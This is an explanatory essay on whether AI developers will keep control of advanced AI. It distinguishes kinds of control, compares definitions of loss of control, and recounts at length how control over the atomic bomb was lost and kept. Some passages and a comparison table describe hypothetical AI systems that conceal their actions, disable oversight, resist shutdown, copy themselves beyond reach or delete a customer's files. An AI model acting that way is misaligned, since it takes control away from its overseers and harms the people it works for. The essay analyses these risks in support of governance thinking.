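# Will developers keep control of advanced AI? The historical record of innovators losing control of powerful technologies

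## What would it mean for developers to lose control?

A few companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and one of the main disputes in AI safety is whether those companies will keep control of them. Pessimists often point out that the inventors of earlier technologies, from the printing press to the atomic bomb, could not determine what became of their work, and argue that the makers of AI should expect the same or worse. But "control" means different things in different examples. A printer whose press spreads heresy has lost control over how the press is used, while an engineer whose machine will not switch off has lost control of the machine itself.

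The behaviour of a present-day AI model depends on its *weights*, numbers learned in training and stored in a file. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the file for others to download, run and alter, as Meta did with Llama 4. Developers of closed models keep the file private and let customers send requests to the model. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a command line. *Frontier developers* are the organisations that build the most capable models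 of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Four kinds of control

An innovator has *exclusive possession* of a technology when no one else can make or use it without the innovator's permission. *Authority over use* is the power to decide who uses the technology and for what. *Operational control* means that the technology does what its operators intend and they can correct or stop it. *Control over effects* is the ability to steer the technology's wider social and physical consequences.

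Suppose a company invents a robot that weeds fields, keeps the design secret and leases the machines to vegetable farms. If a rival works out the design and a court lets it sell copies, provided its customers follow the original company's terms of use, the company loses only exclusive possession. If the design stays secret but the government orders the company to send its robots to clear brush along a border, the company loses authority over their use, even though the robots work properly. If a faulty update disables the stop command on one estate and the robots uproot seedlings until their batteries run out, the company loses operational control. Finally, the company could keep all three kinds of control and still be unable to steer the robots' effects. Every machine might work as designed on the farms the company chose, but ten years later the seasonal workers could have left the district,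 the village school could have closed, and a weed could have evolved that looks enough like a carrot top to get past the cameras.

In real cases, one loss often leads to another. A thief who copies a model's weights ends both the developer's exclusive possession of the model and its authority over what the copy is used for. Bengio and colleagues point out that the thief could also remove the safeguards.

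### Loss, transfer and release

*Loss* means that somebody takes control against the holder's will, or that control fails. In a *transfer*, control passes to another party, as when Google acquired the AI company DeepMind. In a *release*, the holder gives up control by choice.

Published weights are the standard example of release in AI. Once they are out, nobody can recall every copy, whether the developer posted them or a thief leaked them. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but a motivated person will find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can repair a flaw in a closed model for all its customers at once, but with an open-weight model it can only offer the repair and hope that people install it. A company that gives up exclusive possession on purpose may therefore discover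 later that it also gave up much of its ability to correct the model. Release comes in degrees, and Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to publication of the weights, training data and code without restrictions on use.

Losses also differ in how long they last. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on whether people could regain control at extreme cost or not at all. Besides extinction, its definition of permanent loss includes dystopias and futures in which humanity survives but is marginal, because these outcomes would stay locked in indefinitely.

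Debates about AI often blur the distinction between *developer control*, which is control by the organisation that built a system, and *human control*, which is control by any people at all. If a state sends soldiers into a laboratory and puts its own officials in charge, the developer loses control, but people still direct the system and can turn it off. An AI system that nobody can stop would end both kinds of control. The history of inventors losing their inventions to governments, thieves and competitors is good evidence about which humans end up in charge, but much weaker evidence that humans will lose control altogether.

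### The claim that makers lose control

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote one of the best-known versions of the historical argument. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), which his publisher reprinted from his 2023 book, he writes that makers "quickly lose control over the path their inventions take" once those inventions are out in the world.

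In Suleyman's telling, Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and for helping the blind, and was horrified when most customers wanted music. Suleyman also cites Johannes Gutenberg, who wanted to make money from printing Bibles and whose press helped to set off the Reformation, and the manufacturers who put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators with no intention of making a hole in the ozone layer. These accounts are brief, and the inventors' motives were probably less simple. But even as told, they describe technologies that worked. The makers lost control over the effects, if they ever had any, because they failed to foresee or steer them.

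Some of Suleyman's other examples concern authority over how a technology is used. He writes that Alfred Nobel intended his explosives only for mining and railway construction, and that the designers of the atomic bomb had no power to prevent a nuclear war. His examples of opioid dependence, weakened antibiotics and debris in orbit again concern a technology's effects. None of the examples in the passage involves a machine that stops responding to its operator.

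Most warnings about advanced AI concern developers losing the ability to oversee or stop the system itself. Bengio and colleagues discuss hypothetical systems that conceal what they are doing, disable oversight or resist shutdown, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that nobody could control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The phonograph offers almost no evidence about this kind of loss, because Edison could always stop the machine. Suleyman's list does support the prediction that AI will have consequences its developers neither planned nor wanted, but a person could accept that prediction and still believe that developers will always be able to switch the AI off.

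Suleyman's remedy is *containment*, which *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, defines as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down technologies. In the reprinted passage, the term also covers preventing a technology from spreading and checking its unintended consequences. Preventing the spread requires control over who possesses the technology, closing it down requires authority over its use or operational control, and checking its consequences requires control over its effects. If containment fails, it is therefore unclear which kind of control was lost and who lost it, since a state may contain a technology long after its inventor has lost control of it.

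Suleyman and Bhaskar's boldest historical claim is that almost every foundational technology follows a "single, seemingly immutable law": it becomes cheaper and easier to use, and it proliferates. If this is true, developers would struggle to keep exclusive possession of advanced AI. It would not imply a loss of operational control, since cheap and common machines can usually still be switched off. The pattern is also partly a selection effect, because a technology that stayed scarce would seldom be called "foundational".

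*AI's Wave*, a 2024 critical review by Mitcham and Fuchs, follows Suleyman's argument through his chapter titles, which run from "Containment Is Not Possible" to "Containment Must Be Possible" and then to ten steps for achieving it. Mitcham and Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would criticise the wave metaphor as simplistic. They also note that the "we" who must do the containing is sometimes the book's authors, sometimes AI researchers, sometimes the West and sometimes all of humanity. Suleyman candidly admits that no functional "we" exists and proposes to build one. This is a large concession, because control always belongs to somebody, and a theory of containment is incomplete if it doesn't identify who would do the containing.

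### Possible, likely, the default, inevitable

Suleyman's claims also vary in strength. In the title of the first chapter, he calls containment impossible without qualification, but in the text he writes only that containing the wave "appears" impossible and asks what would follow if it were. Elsewhere he writes that decisions made at the source can still shape outcomes. There are four different claims here, and they need different evidence.

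Showing one route to loss of control is enough to show that it is *possible*, and a single well-documented case may do this. Showing that it is *likely* requires specifying a period of time and counting the innovators who kept control, who tend to be left out because their stories are less interesting. Loss is *the default* if it happens unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to prevent it. That effort can be easy, as it is for people who ride bicycles, which fall over by default. Loss is *inevitable* only if no available effort would prevent it. No number of past losses can establish that, and a single case in which an innovator kept control under comparable conditions is strong evidence against it. People who believe that technology's course is fixed regardless of anyone's choices are making this claim of inevitability.

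AI experts do not agree on any of the four. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described some experts who considered loss of control implausible, some who considered it likely, and some who saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be severe. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that experts still disagreed widely, and traced this to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. In their account, loss of control requires a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. An argument that loss of control is inevitable must therefore show that all three conditions will hold whatever developers do, while an argument that it is possible requires only that nobody can rule out the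 combination.

### What AI researchers mean by loss of control

The AI literature has no settled definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries offer enough support for a common and usable one. Yet California's Senate Bill 53 already includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date", and the paper adds that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event.

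Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside *anyone's* control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Because the definition says "anyone's", it concerns human control in general, so a company whose model is stolen has not suffered loss of control in this sense as long as the thief can direct the model. The definition also excludes ordinary misbehaviour that operators can correct. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for decisions so heavily that their own control withers, and treat parts of that problem under human autonomy. Their glossary keeps an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which is not quite equivalent. If the only remedy were to shut down every data centre on a continent, the path would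 be clear but extremely costly, so the case would meet the main definition but not the glossary's.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety rules, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, define loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to operational control in the sense used here. The loss need not be permanent. Irreversibility is only one of several features that contribute to a risk being "systemic", the class of large-scale risks that the code addresses. The code excludes small mishaps because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. It treats theft as a security problem, and a single glossary entry covers the removal of weights by an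 unauthorised person and by the model itself. Cyberattacks and weapons built with the help of an obedient model come under other headings, and loss of control does not include the slow social effects of a model that works as intended.

Neither definition has much to do with developers in particular. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, comes closer because it refers to a system's human operator. Under this definition, the operator loses control when the system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to an earlier safe state. The institute also grades warnings from 0 to 5, whereas older writing on AI safety tended to treat control as something people either have or lack.

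*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) criticizes most of this literature for describing loss of control without first explaining what control is. The paper defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would be met anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count. Whoever is in control, whether a person, a company or humanity, must also be able to revise their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to handle the obstacles they meet. The people and systems they delegate to must have goals compatible enough with their own. If any of these conditions fails, whoever is in control loses some of it.

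The paper expresses control as a function of two variables, *f*(*g*, *s*), where *g* is a goal, *s* is the system for reaching it, and the value is yes or no. A delivery company can have control over whether its parcels go out on time but not over how a driver handles the van. The four kinds of control correspond to four goals: keeping a design secret, choosing its users, stopping the machine and preventing unemployment. The same developer can have control over some of these and not others.

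By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as they would if fabricated evidence swamped the courts. It also follows that nobody has absolute control of anything, which makes the definition almost too broad. It covers both an AI takeover and an airline chatbot that gives discounts against company policy, an example from Chin and colleagues. They accept this breadth and insist on always asking who is in control, and at what level.

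Four invented cases bring out how far the definitions differ.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | EU code | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief runs a stolen model, which obeys | No: the thief is in control | No: a security failure | Yes for the developer, no for the thief |
| An agent deletes a customer's files; staff stop it within the hour | No: recovery is cheap | Doubtful: direction failed, shutdown worked, and the impact is small | Yes, at a low level |
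| Agents copy themselves to servers that nobody can shut down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials depend on a model whose advice they can no longer judge | No: passive loss | Probably not: they can still switch it off | Yes |

Only the third case counts as losing control under all three definitions. The first case most resembles the common historical story, in which an inventor's creation ends up serving somebody else, but two of the three definitions exclude it.

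### Five questions for a historical case

Before any episode from the past can serve as evidence about AI, five things about it have to be clear.

1. Which kind of control did the innovator hold? Chin and colleagues cite an objection, which Lee raised in 2021, that people never had control over AI and so cannot lose it. As a check on particular cases it is a fair one. Gutenberg had no say over what other printers published, and it is odd to count that as something he lost.
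2. Who lost it: an inventor, a company, a state, or everybody?
3. To whom or what did it go? A rival, a government and a crowd of customers are all human. Control may also pass to nobody, or, in the case people fear with AI, to the technology itself.
4. What caused the loss? Theft, a court order and a design fault call for different precautions, and a sale or a voluntary publication is not a loss in the first place.
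5. Did anyone recover it, and at what cost? Those who regain control need not be those who lost it. Governments eventually agreed to phase out CFCs, and so gained a measure of control over the ozone layer that no refrigerator manufacturer had ever held.

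## What control of the atomic bomb was lost, and what was kept?

Nuclear weapons are a common historical analogy for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use it. The physicists who first saw that a bomb was possible soon lost any say over it, and the United States lost its monopoly four years after its first test. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no weapon is publicly known to have produced a nuclear explosion by accident.

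### Szilard's secret

In an atomic bomb, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium. This fission releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He realised that it might make a bomb, and in 1934 he applied for a patent. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* explains that patents were the only way scientists at the time could limit what people did with their work. Szilard assigned the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

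Leo Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction achieved very little. *New report* (MIRI, 2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves open whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and concludes that the patent did neither. Szilard later wrote that he "did not want this patent to become public" (quoted in Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). A patent lets its owner sue competitors, which is of little use against a government preparing for war. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also had the same idea independently in 1934.

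News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down something he thought would probably never happen, and Szilard by assuming it would happen and taking precautions. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to investigate whether fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. He said he might later cable to propose that everyone hold back their results.

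In March both laboratories found that fission released neutrons. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a page from an official American history, quotes Szilard as recalling that he had little doubt that night that "the world was headed for grief". The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, argued for secrecy. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he was outnumbered two to one, so he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to hold the papers. Then Szilard learned that the French had already published. Their note revealed that fission released neutrons but not how many, and the number would determine whether a chain reaction could work.

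Szilard's friends therefore cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to help. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also went along, although he doubted that anybody could keep such a secret from military experts.

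Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of science, but Weart found that he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. As far as they knew, the scheme came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and nobody of Fermi's or Bohr's rank had written in support. The French would lose the credit, and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power, if they kept quiet and others didn't. They had also heard about an American news report that seemed to show the secret was already public, although it concerned a different and harmless effect. And they thought a bomb was many years away, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating the rare form of uranium that a practical bomb needs.

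Their next paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the German war office soon had a secret project. MIRI attributes several countries' weapons programmes to the publication. Weart, more narrowly, credits it with official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Joliot-Curie's silence might not have delayed others much. By Ord's account, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of fission becoming known.

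Ord connects this kind of situation with the *unilateralist's curse*. If any member of a group can publish alone, whoever is most optimistic about publishing makes the decision, even when most of the others think it is a mistake. The vote at Columbia avoided this problem because Fermi agreed to be bound by it, but the researchers in Paris had made no such agreement.

Szilard's second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went much better. He withheld his own paper on the design of a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when asked to withhold his measurement showing that carbon would work in one, but his head of department sided with Szilard. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never got enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium, though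 he did not fully realise this. By the summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them, without any involvement from the government.

Conditions had changed since 1939. France was collapsing, and American physicists felt that they were practically at war. Breit's committee could also reach almost every important American paper through a few editors. A year earlier, a single foreign laboratory had wrecked the scheme by mailing an article to *Nature*. According to MIRI, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Ord adds that Soviet scientists published accurate figures for carbon in a prominent journal, and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

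### How the scientists lost authority over the bomb

While trying to keep fission from the Germans, Szilard also tried to interest the American government in it. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be feasible. Roosevelt set up a committee, which did very little. The United States made a serious commitment only after a British committee, known as MAUD, concluded that a uranium bomb would work and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why the Americans had not responded. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. At its peak, Ord estimates, it employed a thousandth of the American population, and scientific work made up only 8% of its cost. The physicists could not have built the bomb without a government, and once they had persuaded one to build it,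 the government made the decisions, so the physicists had transferred most of their authority over the bomb's use rather than losing it.

Roosevelt kept the American scientists out of atomic policy. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told him that British scientists were advising on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt preferred to leave policy to a small political committee, and Bush told the American scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy ideas. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, since much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists, while the politicians spent very little time on it.

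Some scientists tried to influence policy anyway. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to bring the Soviet Union into an agreement before anyone used the bomb. Roosevelt was receptive, according to Ord, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The Franck Report recommended first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. That month an official panel of four physicists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender and reluctantly concluded that there was none.

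On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him. Ord writes that Groves, who had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, retaliated against him and dismissed many of the signatories.

It is hard to say how much authority these scientists ever had. Many joined so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb, but nobody promised them that the work would stop if he failed to get one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project continued. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. The scientists could still have refused to work, but very few did. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, in late 1944,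 is the only one known to have quit for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished.

Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, kept some influence for longer. He chaired the committee of scientists that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1949 he opposed a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after hearings on his past communist associations and his conduct in the hydrogen bomb debate, the commission took away his security clearance, which ended his access to secret papers about the bomb. The US government voided the decision in 2022, long after his death.

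### Britain, the spies and the end of the monopoly

Britain was the first to lose its share of control over the bomb. Its scientists had worked out that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American programme missed for two years, and Ord considers it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves called that help "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb. In 1943 British scientists joined the work at Los Alamos. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the collaboration would continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. The British controlled neither the factories nor Congress, but they kept their own knowledge. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, and the United States restored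 close cooperation in 1958.

By the time Congress shut out the British, the Soviet Union had been reading British and American secrets for years. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave Moscow a summary of the MAUD committee's report. The head of the American uranium committee had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, so Soviet officials may have learned of its contents before those scientists did. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked on the British programme, went to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed on detailed documents about implosion, the technique of compressing plutonium with explosives. The spies passed on 10,000 typewritten pages in all, by a Soviet estimate. Ord reports that historians often credit them with saving the Soviet programme one or two years. The spies seldom wanted money, and many believed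 they were helping an ally and the world.

The Americans also gave information away by accident. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from American journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to establish what scientists could and could not discuss. Its first version contained a sentence about *reactor poisoning*, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and suppress the reaction. The editors removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

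A more valuable secret was that a bomb could be built. Before 1945, a government could spend a fortune trying to build one and fail, a gamble Ord compares to an auction in which the losers also pay. Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. Security at Los Alamos could not have protected this secret, because using the bomb revealed it.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Their estimate was almost exact if counted from the first American test in July 1945. Yet in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Some American officials had hoped that a shortage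 of uranium would hold the Soviets back, since the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. But uranium is plentiful in lower-grade ore, and uranium the Soviets found in Germany let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier.

Scholars disagree about how useful secrecy was. In MIRI's summary, Grace gives Szilard some credit for keeping sensitive results out of print and encouraging others to do the same. Ord is more pessimistic, and expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, a project's key ideas would reach its rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A leader who plans to use its lead for last-minute safety work may therefore find that it has no lead. He acknowledges that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and that they had an unusual number of foreign sympathisers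 to draw on. Zaidi and Dafoe are more concerned about the harm secrecy does to the side that practises it. Hatz reports their argument that it can impair a government's own deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. The history supports using secrecy to gain time but gives little reason to expect a monopoly to last.

### The plans for international control

Some American officials hoped to use the monopoly, while it lasted, to put the bomb under international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every atomic plant that could serve a weapons programme. Countries could still build power stations, using fuel from the authority. The report argued that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed spreading the authority's plants among many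 countries, so that no single country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. The report wrongly assumed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, altered it considerably. His version, the Baruch Plan, removed the UN Security Council permanent members' veto over atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had given up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have walked away after the survey at little cost. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months,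 let each country punish its own violators and keep the Security Council veto. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, and that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. The United States also had less to offer than it seemed, because Soviet spies had already obtained many of the secrets it was proposing to share in stages. Nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

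### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) treats this warning as typical of the pessimism of the time. It counts only ten countries that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, although dozens could have. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for arms control and describing what might happen without it, so the low number doesn't prove him wrong, and may even mean that people took his warning seriously.

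The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the highly enriched uranium or plutonium it needs, neither of which occurs in nature in usable form. According to Ord, about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget went on enriching uranium. The MAUD committee had guessed that an enrichment plant would cost 20 million dollars, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. Spies could give another country the design of such a plant, but that country still had to build it. The plants are also large, difficult to hide and dependent on specialised suppliers, which makes inspection easier.

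Governments built the non-proliferation system around this bottleneck. They created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries that already had the bomb could keep it, and the others that joined promised not to acquire one, accepted inspection and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1974 the main supplier countries began to coordinate their export controls. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology, probably accelerated proliferation, though it also led to important parts of today's controls.

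Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues about why the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. But by 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Alliances also mattered. West Germany and Japan could both have built a bomb but relied on American protection instead, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes.

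*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, 1995) offers another explanation. It argues that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from each other and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle or when to distrust a computer simulation. The paper draws on interviews with American designers and on the history of the Soviet and British programmes, which took years to produce their own bombs despite having detailed information about the American one. It concludes that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented if designers stopped working and trained no successors.

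The need for tacit knowledge has probably slowed proliferation without preventing much of it. In an experiment at the American weapons laboratory at Livermore in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience designed a credible implosion bomb from public sources. They did not have to build it, so the experiment did not test machining and assembly skills, which may be the hardest to acquire. Still, Britain, France and China all eventually built bombs. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material seems to be a stronger barrier than the need for tacit knowledge.

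South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It secretly made six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its government faced fewer threats as the Cold War ended and was preparing to hand over power, so its example may be hard for other countries to follow. But South Africa could have kept the bombs, so its choice is evidence against the idea that countries never give up a powerful weapon.

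Governments did lose some control over the supply of bomb material when centrifuge technology spread. The Manhattan Project had abandoned the centrifuge, a machine that separates uranium by spinning it as a gas, but small teams made it work after the war, and Ord estimates that it is about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. European firms lost exclusive possession of the machine in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He used them to help Pakistan enrich uranium for a bomb, and his network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya surrendered its equipment after American and British officials intercepted a shipment in 2003.

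North Korea had another route to the bomb, a reactor that produced plutonium. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Treaties and sanctions did not stop its government, which was prepared to accept isolation and poverty. They may have discouraged other governments, but nobody can measure that effect. The control that survived belongs to governments, including several that did not have the bomb in 1945, and not to the scientists who began the work.

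### Miscalculations, accidents and false alarms

In 1942 Teller worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea and burn the whole planet. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that this could not happen. They were right, but wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and Ord doubts that the check was reliable enough given the stakes.

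He compares it with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 5 megatons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form they were counting on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The bomb went off on command, but they had badly misjudged what it would do, even though they had spent much longer on this calculation than Teller's group had spent on the atmosphere.

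In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and that bomb went through most of the steps that normally arm it. Parker Jones, a weapons safety specialist at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for many of the bomb's components, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe.

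False alarms threatened operational control in a different way, because commanders might have used working weapons in response to a computer error. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

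Governments answered these dangers with different measures. *Permissive action links* are coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, mainly because it feared that allied troops or a rogue officer might use American bombs stationed in Europe. The locks do little to prevent a detonation in a crash like the one at Goldsboro. To reduce that risk, engineers gave later bombs switches that respond only to a distinctive electrical signal, unlikely to occur by chance, and made parts needed for detonation stop working early in a fire. Neither locks nor switches would prevent a launch if a president supplied the correct code because a computer had falsely reported an attack. Protection against false alarms depends on independent sensors and on the judgement of people like Petrov.

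### Sound design or luck?

No nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945. There has also been no accidental nuclear explosion, although the American military has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. One possible explanation is that the precautions worked. At Goldsboro, the last remaining safety device stopped the bomb. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, people checked the warnings and correctly rejected them.

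Others credit luck. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), went through American military records and found many more near-misses than the official picture suggested. He argued that they fitted *normal accident theory* better than the theory that well-run organisations can make complex, tightly connected systems safe. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are unavoidable in such systems. On this view, history could have gone differently if another officer had been in Petrov's place or a switch had failed at Goldsboro. The clean record also involves a selection effect, because fewer people might be around to study it if there had been a full-scale nuclear war.

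If each of the 32 accidents had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, the United States would still have had about a one in twenty chance of avoiding one every time. The absence of any nuclear explosion is therefore fairly good evidence that the chance per accident was below 9%, but not that it was tiny. This calculation treats the accidents as equally dangerous and independent, which they weren't, and later bombs were safer than the one at Goldsboro.

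The evidence about war is thinner. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for the 77 years since the first Soviet test would be about 46%, so the peace so far is quite consistent with a risk of that size. At 4% a year, the chance would be only about 4%. The record therefore gives some reason to reject the highest estimates, but it isn't enough to distinguish a safe system from one with a 1% risk every year. The case for good design is stronger for accidental explosions than for accidental war, because engineers could test their switches and repair the faults they found, while no one can run a comparable test for war.

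## What happens when a technology can reproduce?

People have to build each atomic bomb, using material from facilities that governments can monitor. But an organism that escapes from a laboratory reproduces on its own if it finds food and a mate, or a host to infect. The people who lost it then have to catch its offspring faster than they appear.

### The arithmetic of an escape

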